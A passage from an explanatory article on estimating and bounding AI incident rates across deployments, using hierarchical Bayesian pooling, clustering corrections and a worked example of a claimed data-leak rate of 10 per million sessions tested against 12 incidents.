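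log[p_j / (1 − p_j)] = θ_j, with θ_j drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ

The left-hand side is the logit, or log odds, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. Both m and σ have prior distributions, and the software draws thousands of plausible sets of values for all the parameters.

The estimated success rates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Ordinary binomial intervals would be 44.2% to 49.8% and 83.1% to 84.9%, almost the same as the hierarchical ones. With thousands of answers per domain, partial pooling had very little to correct. Luettgau and colleagues report that the hierarchical intervals are much wider than the simple standard errors, and warn that the simple analysis makes people overconfident. But a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it should be wider than a single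 standard error even when the two analyses agree.

The overall score changed much more. A simple average of all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is roughly 67%, midway between the two domains. It measures something different from the simple average, because it weights the domains equally regardless of how many questions each has.

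The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four sets of questions. Its analysis adds a level to the hierarchy. Each set's result comes from a distribution around its domain's result, and each domain's result comes from a distribution around the model's. GPT-4o did better on one coding set and one reasoning set, and ordinary t-tests found the same two differences. The hierarchical analysis also showed that the reasoning gap was smaller than the coding gap, but a simple interval for each difference would have shown this too.

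The third example is closer to incident data. Four models attempted 165 agent tasks, about ten times each in a given setting, and usually either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. Luettgau and colleagues use a beta-binomial model because a plain binomial model fits such results poorly.

Their rule for comparing two models can mislead when there is little data on one of them. They conclude that the models perform equally well if the narrower interval lies completely inside the wider one. An AI deployment with very few sessions could have an interval of 0 to 50 incidents per 1,000 sessions, which would contain the interval of almost any other deployment without showing that their rates are similar.

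### The same deployments or new ones

Differences in incident rates between deployments widen some intervals but not others. Suppose deployment i has rate λ_i and exposure E_i next month. If the rates are stable and the incidents independent, its count is Poisson with mean λ_iE_i. A sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so the total for the same deployments is Poisson with mean Σλ_iE_i, however much the rates differ. This is why the weekly total for the same 1,000 users in the earlier example varied no more than a Poisson count.

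A new deployment's incident rate is unknown. If rates across deployments follow a gamma distribution with mean μ and shape k, the count in exposure E is negative binomial, as for the shell workers, with mean μE and variance μE + (μE)²/k. For a deployment that already has x incidents in exposure E₀, the forecast is still negative binomial, but k becomes k + x and μ becomes (k + x)/(k/μ + E₀). As the deployment's record grows, the second term of the variance shrinks and the forecast approaches a Poisson distribution.

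Suppose that 25 deployments of equal size average 4 incidents each a month, and k = 1.32 as for the disk drives. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast error, first if the developer knows the average rate and then if the developer estimates it from one month with 100 incidents:

| Forecast for next month | Expected incidents | Average rate known | Average estimated from one month |
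|---|---|---|---|
| Total for the same 25 deployments | 100 | 10 | 14 |
| Total for 25 new deployments | 100 | 20 | 28 |
| One new deployment | 4 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

A Poisson forecast for one new deployment would have a standard deviation of only 2 and a 95% range of 1 to 8 incidents, compared with 0 to 15 under the negative binomial. It would put the chance of ten or more incidents at 0.8% instead of 9.5%. Collecting more data from the existing 25 deployments would barely improve the forecast, because almost all of the uncertainty is about what kind of deployment the new one will be.

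The interval for the average rate also depends on which deployments it covers. The 25 deployments averaged 4 incidents each, with an approximate Poisson interval of 3.2 to 4.8 for those particular deployments. For the average over all the deployments the developer might sign up, the interval is 2.4 to 5.6. Anyone publishing a failure rate should therefore say which average it describes.

Over the nine test periods, Amer and Long's method predicted 769 failures among Backblaze drive models with no earlier record, but only 126 occurred. Two Seagate models in 2020 accounted for most of the error, with 587 failures predicted and 43 observed. Even so, the 95% intervals for new drive models were wide enough to contain the actual count 94% of the time.

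The Poisson result for these deployments assumes stable rates, and the 47% coverage for established drive models shows how badly that assumption can fail. A new version of the AI model could also change every rate at once, as a software update can in a fleet of cars. If it multiplies all the rates by a shared factor with a standard deviation of 30%, the standard deviation of the total for the 25 deployments rises from 10 to about 32.

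### Deployments that may not belong together

A coding assistant and a companion chatbot may have so little in common that one's incident rate is almost no help in estimating the other's. Pooling them would then raise a safe deployment's estimate and lower a risky one's without justification. The engineer Jon Elerath made this objection about disk drives in a 2007 article that Amer and Long quote, warning that subpopulations with different failure patterns "should not be grouped together for analyses".

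The usual reply is to include the deployments' known attributes, as Amer and Long did with the manufacturer and capacity of drives. A developer could use product type, whether the AI system can take actions, and whether the public can use it. Each deployment's estimate then moves towards the average for similar deployments. In the Backblaze forecasts, manufacturer and capacity clearly improved the expected counts but improved the score of the full distributions by only 1 unit. The two Seagate models also show that a new unit can differ greatly from what its attributes predict.

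Pooling also does less damage when the deployments differ a lot, because the estimate of k is then small and each deployment keeps most of its own rate. Pooling needs more care when it decides an unclear result. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on ending AI tests early, compares full and shortened tests and uses a hierarchical model to settle the comparisons that are undecided on their own. This is reasonable if the comparisons are alike, but one that differs from the rest could get the wrong verdict.

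### Dangerous outliers

With enough data, pooling does not hide the deployment that most needs attention. Backblaze's worst large drive model, the 3-terabyte Seagate ST3000DM001, had 1,708 failures among 4,707 drives. The multiplier predicted from its attributes was 2.9, but the pooled estimate is 6.87, only about 0.1% below the ratio from its own data.

The danger is greater early in a deployment. Suppose a new deployment has 7 incidents where 1 was expected. With k = 1.32 and μ = 1, the pooled multiplier is 8.32/2.32, or 3.6, about half the observed ratio of 7. Very high rates are so unlikely under a gamma distribution that the formula treats much of the excess as chance.

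A distribution with a heavier tail allows more extreme rates, so it shrinks the estimates for such cases less toward the average. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and variance gives a multiplier of 4.1. A Student t distribution on the log scale, with 3 degrees of freedom, a median of 0.82 and a scale of 0.6, gives about 5.3. The choice of distribution matters much less once the deployment has a hundred incidents.

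A developer should also look at more than the posterior average. Even under the gamma distribution, there is about a 65% chance that this deployment's true rate is more than three times the average, which is reason enough to investigate. Publishing the raw count beside the pooled estimate would let readers see the outlier.

### Too few groups to measure the spread

Partial pooling needs an estimate of how much the groups differ, and a handful of groups gives a very poor one. Suppose that log rates follow a normal distribution and that each group has enough data to determine its own rate exactly. The true standard deviation between groups could then still lie anywhere in these 95% ranges:

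| Groups | True standard deviation ÷ estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 99 | 0.88 to 1.16 |

Real groups have limited data, which makes the estimate worse. Even with 99 drive models, a fully Bayesian version of Amer and Long's analysis gives a range for k of about 0.8 to 1.7. The shape of the distribution is also uncertain. For the ten pumps, a lognormal curve with the mean and variance of the observed log rates has an average of 1.0 failure per 1,000 hours, compared with 0.65 for the gamma. The forecast for a new pump therefore depends heavily on which curve is used, and ten pumps are too few to determine that choice.

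With few groups, the best-fitting spread may even be zero, which turns partial pooling into complete pooling. A Bayesian analysis avoids this by giving the spread a prior distribution, but the result can then depend mostly on the prior. In the first HiBayES example, the prior for σ puts 95% of its weight below 0.2, while the two domains are about 1.8 apart on the logit scale. The prior hardly affects the estimates for coding and reasoning, which have thousands of answers each, but it would make a forecast for a third domain much too narrow. Under that prior, σ is estimated at about 0.35, and the 95% range for a new domain is roughly 48% to 83%. The two domains in the data, at 47% and 84%, both fall just outside that range.

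Luettgau and colleagues defend subjective priors on the grounds that readers can criticize a stated prior, whereas the assumptions behind a conventional test often go unnoticed. This is a good reason to publish the prior, but not to trust any particular one. For the agent tasks, their prior gives a 41% chance that the correlation ρ between attempts at the same task is below 0.1. Bowyer and colleagues' prior for clustered questions puts that chance at about 1 in 8,000. The two are not quite the same quantity, because the HiBayES model has a separate term for each task's difficulty, but the gap shows how widely analysts' priors can differ. A developer with five integrations should therefore calculate the interval for a new integration under several priors for the spread, and publish the whole range if the answers differ.

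## Revising a claimed failure rate after 12 incidents in 40 integrations

In a constructed example, an AI assistant runs in 40 integrations, each with 50,000 sessions in a quarter, for a total of 2 million. An incident is a session in which the assistant shows one customer's data to another. Before launch, the developer claimed a rate of at most 10 incidents per million sessions. Twelve incidents occur in the quarter, with eight in one integration, two in another, one in each of two more, and none in the other 36.

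A developer would normally make such a claim in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists incident trends and alert thresholds among the evidence that keeps a safety case valid as the system changes. Pan and colleagues want measured results for the exact configuration in use, because a new prompt, model or tool can invalidate the old evidence. This example assumes for simplicity that the configuration did not change during the quarter.

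### The Poisson bound

The estimated rate is 6 incidents per million sessions. Its 95% upper bound is the rate at which 12 or fewer incidents would occur only 5% of the time. Under a Poisson model, that bound is 19.4 expected incidents, or 9.7 per million sessions, so the claim of 10 per million stands.

The margin is small, and a 13th incident would raise the bound to 10.3. This bound is one-sided, like the other upper bounds below. The usual two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of 10.5, so the claim would fail under that stricter rule even without clustering.

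### Allowing for clustering

The 40 counts have a mean of 0.3. Their squares add up to 8² + 2² + 1² + 1² = 70, which gives a variance of

(70 − 12²/40) / 39 = 1.70

The variance-to-mean ratio is therefore 5.7, and k = 0.3² / (1.70 − 0.3), or about 0.064. If all 40 integrations were equally risky and the incidents independent, the chance that at least one integration would have eight or more of the 12 incidents is about three in a billion. The incidents almost certainly cluster, but the data give a poor estimate of how strongly.

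A quasi-Poisson analysis can use 5.7 as the dispersion factor φ, since every integration has the same exposure. The standard error of the total is √(12 × 5.7), or 8.3 incidents, which is 4.1 per million sessions. On the plain scale, the upper bound is

6 + 1.645 × 4.1 = 12.8 per million

The matching lower bound is −0.8, which is impossible, so it is better to work with the logarithm of the rate. Its standard error is 8.3/12, or 0.69, and the upper bound is

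6 × e^(1.645 × 0.69) ≈ 18.6 per million

A negative binomial model gives an even higher upper bound. If each integration's count is negative binomial with the same mean and k, the total is also negative binomial, with shape 40k = 2.57. With k fixed at 0.064, the bound is 28.6 per million, the rate at which 12 or fewer incidents would occur 5% of the time.

| Method | 95% upper bound per million | Claim of 10 supported? |
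|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 9.7 | Yes |
| Quasi-Poisson, plain scale | 12.8 | No |
| Quasi-Poisson, log scale | 18.6 | No |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.064 | 28.6 | No |

The last two bounds differ because the models imply different variances at rates higher than the one observed. With 20 expected incidents, the quasi-Poisson variance would be 113 and the negative binomial variance 176. We can't tell from 12 incidents in a single quarter which model is right.

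The best estimate is still 6 per million, so these results don't show that the claim is false, but the evidence for it is now much weaker. If the true rate were exactly 10 per million, the probability of 12 or fewer incidents would be 4% under the Poisson model and 33% under the negative binomial.

### A stricter claim of 3 per million

If the developer had claimed at most 3 incidents per million sessions, or 6 in the quarter, 12 incidents would be twice the claimed maximum, and a regulator might accuse the developer of breaking its promise. Under the Poisson model, 12 or more incidents would occur only 2% of the time at the claimed rate, so the regulator could reject the claim at the usual 5% level. Under the negative binomial with k = 0.064, the probability is 11%, which is too high to reject the claim at that level.

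Clustering therefore makes it harder both to refute a claimed limit and to confirm one. Under the Poisson model, the data support any claimed limit above 9.7 per million and refute any below 3.5, but can't settle claims in between. The quasi-Poisson analysis, on the log scale, widens this undecided range to 1.9 to 18.6 per million. A developer who cites clustering to defend the claim of 3 therefore has to accept that the data no longer support the claim of 10.

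### Which integrations the claim covers

"At most 10 incidents per million sessions" could describe the average over these 40 integrations, the average over all integrations the developer might sign up, or each integration separately. The conclusion to draw from the 12 incidents depends on which of these is meant.

Partial pooling gives the following rates:

| Incidents in the integration | Number of integrations | Own rate per million | Partially pooled rate per million |
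|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 160 | 133 |
| 2 | 1 | 40 | 34 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| 0 | 36 | 0 | 1.1 |

The pooled rates average 6 per million, but no integration has a rate near 6. A customer of the worst integration faces about 120 times the risk of a customer of one with no recorded incidents.

The Poisson bound of 9.7 can still be right for a claim about the average over these 40 integrations, if each integration's rate is stable and its incidents are independent. Those conditions may not hold here. If all eight incidents in the worst integration came from the same problem on one afternoon, they are closer to a single event, and 9.7 is too low even for the existing integrations.

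If the claim covers the average over similar integrations in general, not just these 40, the clustered bounds of 18.6 or 28.6 apply, because another 40 could have no integration like the worst one here or could have three.

If the claimed rate of 10 per million is meant to apply to every integration, it is false for the one with eight incidents, unless those eight were really one event. At that rate, an integration would have 0.5 expected incidents in 50,000 sessions, and the chance of eight or more would be about 6 in 100 million. The chance of seeing that many in at least one of 40 integrations is still only about 2.5 in a million. The integration with two incidents is much weaker evidence against the claim. At 10 per million, about 9% of integrations would have two or more by chance, which is three or four out of 40.

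A silent integration's own record can't show that it meets the limit either. With no incidents in 50,000 sessions, the Poisson upper bound on its rate is 60 per million, and lowering that to 10 would take about 300,000 sessions without an incident. Pooling data across integrations reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Under the fitted model, each silent integration still has about a 3% chance of a true rate above 10 per million, so one of the 36 probably exceeds the limit.

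A new integration has about an 11% chance of a rate above 10 incidents per million sessions, and about a 5% chance of a rate above 34. It still has an 89% chance of no incidents in its first 50,000 sessions. The average rate is 6 per million, but that figure would be wrong for almost every new customer.

*CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant machine-learning components, records successes and failures separately for each situation in which a component operates, then combines the situations into an overall risk. If it is uncertain which situation a failure belongs to, the method divides the failure between them. A failure with an 80% chance of belonging to situation A and a 20% chance of belonging to B adds 0.8 to A's count and 0.2 to B's. The same rule could help a developer whose log doesn't always identify the integration, but better logging would be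 preferable because dividing failures makes clusters harder to detect.

### Removing the worst integration

Without the worst integration, there are 4 incidents in 1.95 million sessions, or about 2 per million. The variance-to-mean ratio falls from 5.7 to 1.4, and the log-scale upper bound from 18.6 to 5.5. The developer could then claim that the product is well within its limit, apart from one faulty integration.

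The developer can legitimately drop the worst integration to describe the other 39, but doing so to forecast the next 40 is misleading. One integration in 40 was this bad, and if that proportion holds, the next 40 have a 64% chance of including at least one more. Dropping the worst integration also lowers the estimate even when nothing is wrong with that integration. If all 40 had identical rates, the one with the most incidents would usually have two of the 12 by chance, and removing it would cut the estimate from 6 to about 5.1 per million.

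A specific cause would be a better reason for removing the integration. Suppose it reused session identifiers, so the assistant sometimes loaded the wrong customer's history. The developer could then restate the claim to cover only integrations that give every session a new identifier. Anyone can check that condition before an incident happens, and the developer has to apply it to all 40 integrations. If three of the integrations with no incidents also reuse identifiers, the developer must exclude them too. The excluded group then has 8 incidents in 200,000 sessions, or 40 per million, and the remaining 36 integrations have 4 in 1.8 million, or 2.2 per million.

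If the developer has repaired the fault, it is more conservative to keep the old failures and successes and assume the repair changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites this result from a 1997 work by Littlewood and Wright. Under this rule, the developer needs another 35 integrations, each with 50,000 sessions and no incidents, to bring the log-scale bound down to 10. The rule is demanding when the cause is well understood, but sensible when the repair is a new instruction in a prompt, because nobody can verify its effect in advance.

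### Updating rules that assume independence

Salako and Muhammad also calculate how much testing an assessor needs after a few failures. Their example concerns software that acts on request, such as a reactor protection system. The assessor wants a 99% probability that the next 46 requests will all succeed. The table gives the total number of requests the software must have handled, including the ones on which it failed:

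| Failures so far | Uniform prior | Worst-case prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 8 | 41,612 | 220,951 |

The uniform prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For the worst-case column, the assessor states only how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of three ranges. The method then uses the prior that fits those statements and gives the least confidence. With only two ranges, a single failure would reduce that confidence to zero, and later successes could not restore it.

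Both columns assume that requests succeed or fail independently, which can make the test too strict or too lenient. With the uniform prior, eight separate failures add about 37,000 requests to the test, while one failure adds about 4,600. If one fault caused all eight, the assessor would require eight times as much extra evidence as a single fault warrants. The successes may be just as repetitive, and counting each one as separate evidence would make the test too lenient.

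*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update a safety case while the system runs. The method divides the system's operation into windows and counts how often the system stays within a safety threshold in each. Windows without violations raise confidence gradually, and violations lower it at once. Herd and colleagues depart from a standard Bayesian update so that the method responds quickly to danger. They assume the windows are independent. A fault that lasts for ten windows would therefore lower confidence ten times, and ten quiet windows with the same easy customer would raise it ten times.

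Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the independence assumption. They use a model by Klotz with two unknowns: x, the probability that a run fails, and λ, the probability that a run fails if the one before it failed. The correlation between neighbouring runs is

(λ − x) / (1 − x)

which is zero if λ = x. The assessor gives a prior probability that the runs are positively correlated, and the method again finds the least confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs. In an example with self-driving cars, the assessor needed more test miles after consecutive failures than after the same number of isolated ones.

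The Klotz model describes a system that gets stuck in a bad state, so it would help with the 40 integrations only if the incidents came in immediate succession. If the worst integration's eight incidents were scattered over 50,000 sessions, nearly every one would follow a successful session, and the model would treat them as isolated. Modeling a permanently risky integration requires a separate rate for each integration.

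### If there had been no incidents

Suppose instead that all 2 million sessions pass without an incident. The Poisson upper bound is the rate at which this would happen 5% of the time. Since e^(−3.0) is about 0.05, the bound is 3.0 expected incidents, or 1.5 per million sessions.

A record of zeros contains no information about k, so the analyst has to take it from elsewhere. With 40 integrations and a total expected count of M, the negative binomial probability of no incidents is

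P(0) = (1 + M/(40k))^(−40k)

Setting this to 0.05 with k = 0.064 gives M = 5.7, or 2.8 incidents per million sessions. The bound is nearly twice the Poisson bound because the 40 integrations might all happen to be safe. It is still well below 10, so the original claim would stand.

Stronger doubts about independence can have a far larger effect. In one example, Salako and Zhao consider 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.0047%. Allowing a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated raises the bound to 10%, more than 2,000 times as high.

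Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain how a sufficiently sceptical assessor can lose confidence in a system as it passes more tests. Suppose a system fails with probability 1 in 10,000 and its tests are perfectly correlated, so that either all of them fail or none do. It has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or ten million. If the tests were independent, a system with any fixed failure probability above zero would become less likely to pass them all as their number grew.

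A few failures can help in such a case, because they rule out perfect correlation. Allowing for the possibility that the software has no faults also stops the decline, but that is reasonable for a simple shutdown system and not for a language model. The result depends on a worst-case prior, and few assessors would believe that 2 million sessions amounted to a single test. The result is more useful as a reason to check why the log is empty. The sessions may have been unusually easy, or the developer's detector may have missed the failures. The developer could plant known data leaks in each integration's log to see whether the detector finds them.

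### How uncertain k is

The estimate of 0.064 comes almost entirely from one integration. A likelihood calculation, which keeps every value of k that explains the counts reasonably well, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.013 to 0.22. Even that is approximate, because only four integrations had any incidents. The table shows how the conclusions change over this range:

| k | Chance of 12 or fewer incidents at 10 per million | Chance of 12 or more at 3 per million | Upper bound after 12 incidents | Upper bound after none |
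|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 57% | 17% | 1,300 | 82 |
| 0.03 | 44% | 15% | 84 | 6.7 |
| 0.064 | 33% | 11% | 29 | 2.8 |
| 0.22 | 18% | 6% | 14 | 1.8 |
| Infinite (Poisson) | 4% | 2% | 9.7 | 1.5 |

Both upper bounds are per million sessions. For every value of k in the interval, the 12 incidents neither support the claim of 10 nor refute the claim of 3. Both conclusions are fairly robust, although the evidence against the claim of 3 approaches the 5% level at k = 0.22.

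The bounds themselves are not robust. With k = 0.013, a very small share of integrations would carry nearly all of the risk, and a sample of 40 could easily miss them. The average could then be very high without showing up in the record, which is why the table contains a bound of 1,300. That number is not credible as a literal estimate, because it depends on the far tail of a gamma distribution, which we cannot check with these data. With k this low, even a record with no incidents would not support the claim of 10.

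The upper bound on the average rate after 12 incidents changes by a factor of about 93 from one end of the interval for k to the other. Mengesha and colleagues suggest declining to give an estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. By that standard, the bound is barely worth publishing as a single number. The developer could instead publish the 40 counts, which fit in one sentence and let readers try their own value of k.

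The developer needs data from more integrations to reduce the bound for integrations in general by much, because more sessions from the same 40 would do little. A full year of data at the same rates would contain about 48 incidents, but the variance-to-mean ratio would rise to about 20, and the log-scale bound would fall only from 18.6 to about 17.

### Evidence from earlier products

A developer may be able to get the missing information from an earlier product. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends starting from the base rate of harm in the relevant field and refining it as a deployment's own incidents accumulate. A developer could do this for both the average rate and k.

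Borrowing k from an earlier product can lower the bound considerably. Suppose the developer's last assistant ran in 400 integrations, and the data from them gave a reliable estimate of 0.22 for k. Using that value here lowers the negative binomial bound from 29 to 14. But if those 400 customers all installed the same standard connector, while the new customers write their own software, the new integrations probably differ much more from one another. The borrowed k would then be too large, which would make the bound too low.

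Borrowing the rate is riskier. Suppose the earlier product had 8 incidents in 2 million sessions, or 4 per million, and the analyst simply adds the two records together, for a total of 20 incidents in 4 million sessions. Treating both records as Poisson and using the earlier one as a gamma prior gives an upper bound of 7.0 per million, which comfortably supports the claim.

Now the analyst remembers the clustering and divides the new record by 5.7. It then counts as 2.1 incidents in 352,000 sessions, while the old record still counts in full. The bound should rise, but it falls to 6.7, because the old product's lower rate now has 85% of the weight. If the analyst divides both records by 5.7, the bound is 10.0, right at the claimed limit:

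| Records corrected for clustering | Estimate per million | 95% upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| New product only | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Both | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Correcting only one of the records makes the claim look stronger than correcting neither. An analyst who has the old product's total but not its counts by integration cannot make the correction properly and should give that total much less weight.

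Even the last row assumes that the two products have the same underlying rate. The new assistant may use a different model and have access to more customer data, so its rate could be several times higher. One safeguard is to calculate the bound with and without the old record. The bound is 10.0 with the old record and, by the log-scale method, 18.6 without it, so any support for the claim comes from the earlier product.

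### Who should bear the uncertainty

The data neither confirm nor refute the claim of 10 per million, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer cannot show that the rate is below 10, and a regulator would fall far short of showing that it is above 10. Under the Poisson model, the burden of proof would not have mattered, because the developer could have shown that the rate was below 10.

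The developer could reasonably object to a strict rule. Its best estimate is 40% below the limit, and the high upper bounds reflect ignorance about k more than any sign of danger. At the same rate and clustering, it would need nearly 200 integrations, with about 59 incidents, to bring the log-scale bound below 10. A small company might never have that many integrations, so the rule would favour large competitors. The developer could gather the evidence only by exposing more customers to a product it is not yet allowed to call safe.

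An assessor would reply that the developer chose the number, benefits if people believe it, and controls the logs. The developer can find out whether the eight incidents had one cause, look for the same cause in the integrations that reported no incidents, and sign up more varied customers for a trial. If uncertainty counted in its favour, the developer would have less reason to do any of this, or even to record which integration each session came through. Salako and Zhao take the assessor's side and argue that confidence in a system is justified only when the test results withstand the most critical scrutiny.

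The sceptical position also has a drawback, because a worst-case prior can leave a claim unsupported after any realistic amount of testing. A standard that no product can meet does not separate safe products from dangerous ones.

One way to choose is to compare how bad the two errors would be. If we treat the log-scale curve as a probability distribution for the true rate, there is about a 23% chance that the rate exceeds 10 per million, compared with 4% without the correction for clustering. Accepting the claim is then the better decision if wrongly accepting it would be less than about 3.4 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Without the correction, the threshold would be about 25 times. Wrongly accepting the claim may be less than 3.4 times as bad when an incident merely annoys a customer, but it is almost certainly worse than that when incidents leak medical records, and the developer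 should then have to produce more evidence.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models call on providers to collect and analyse data after release, but neither specifies a method of analysis. A provider could therefore report the Poisson bound of 9.7 while a regulator calculates 18.6 from the same 12 incidents. They could avoid that dispute by agreeing before launch on which integrations the claim covers, how to correct for clustering, and what happens if the result is inconclusive. For example, they could agree that an inconclusive result means the existing 40 integrations continue while the developer investigates the worst one and delays new customers. The developer would then bear the burden of proof for new integrations, where uncertainty is greatest because they have no record yet.
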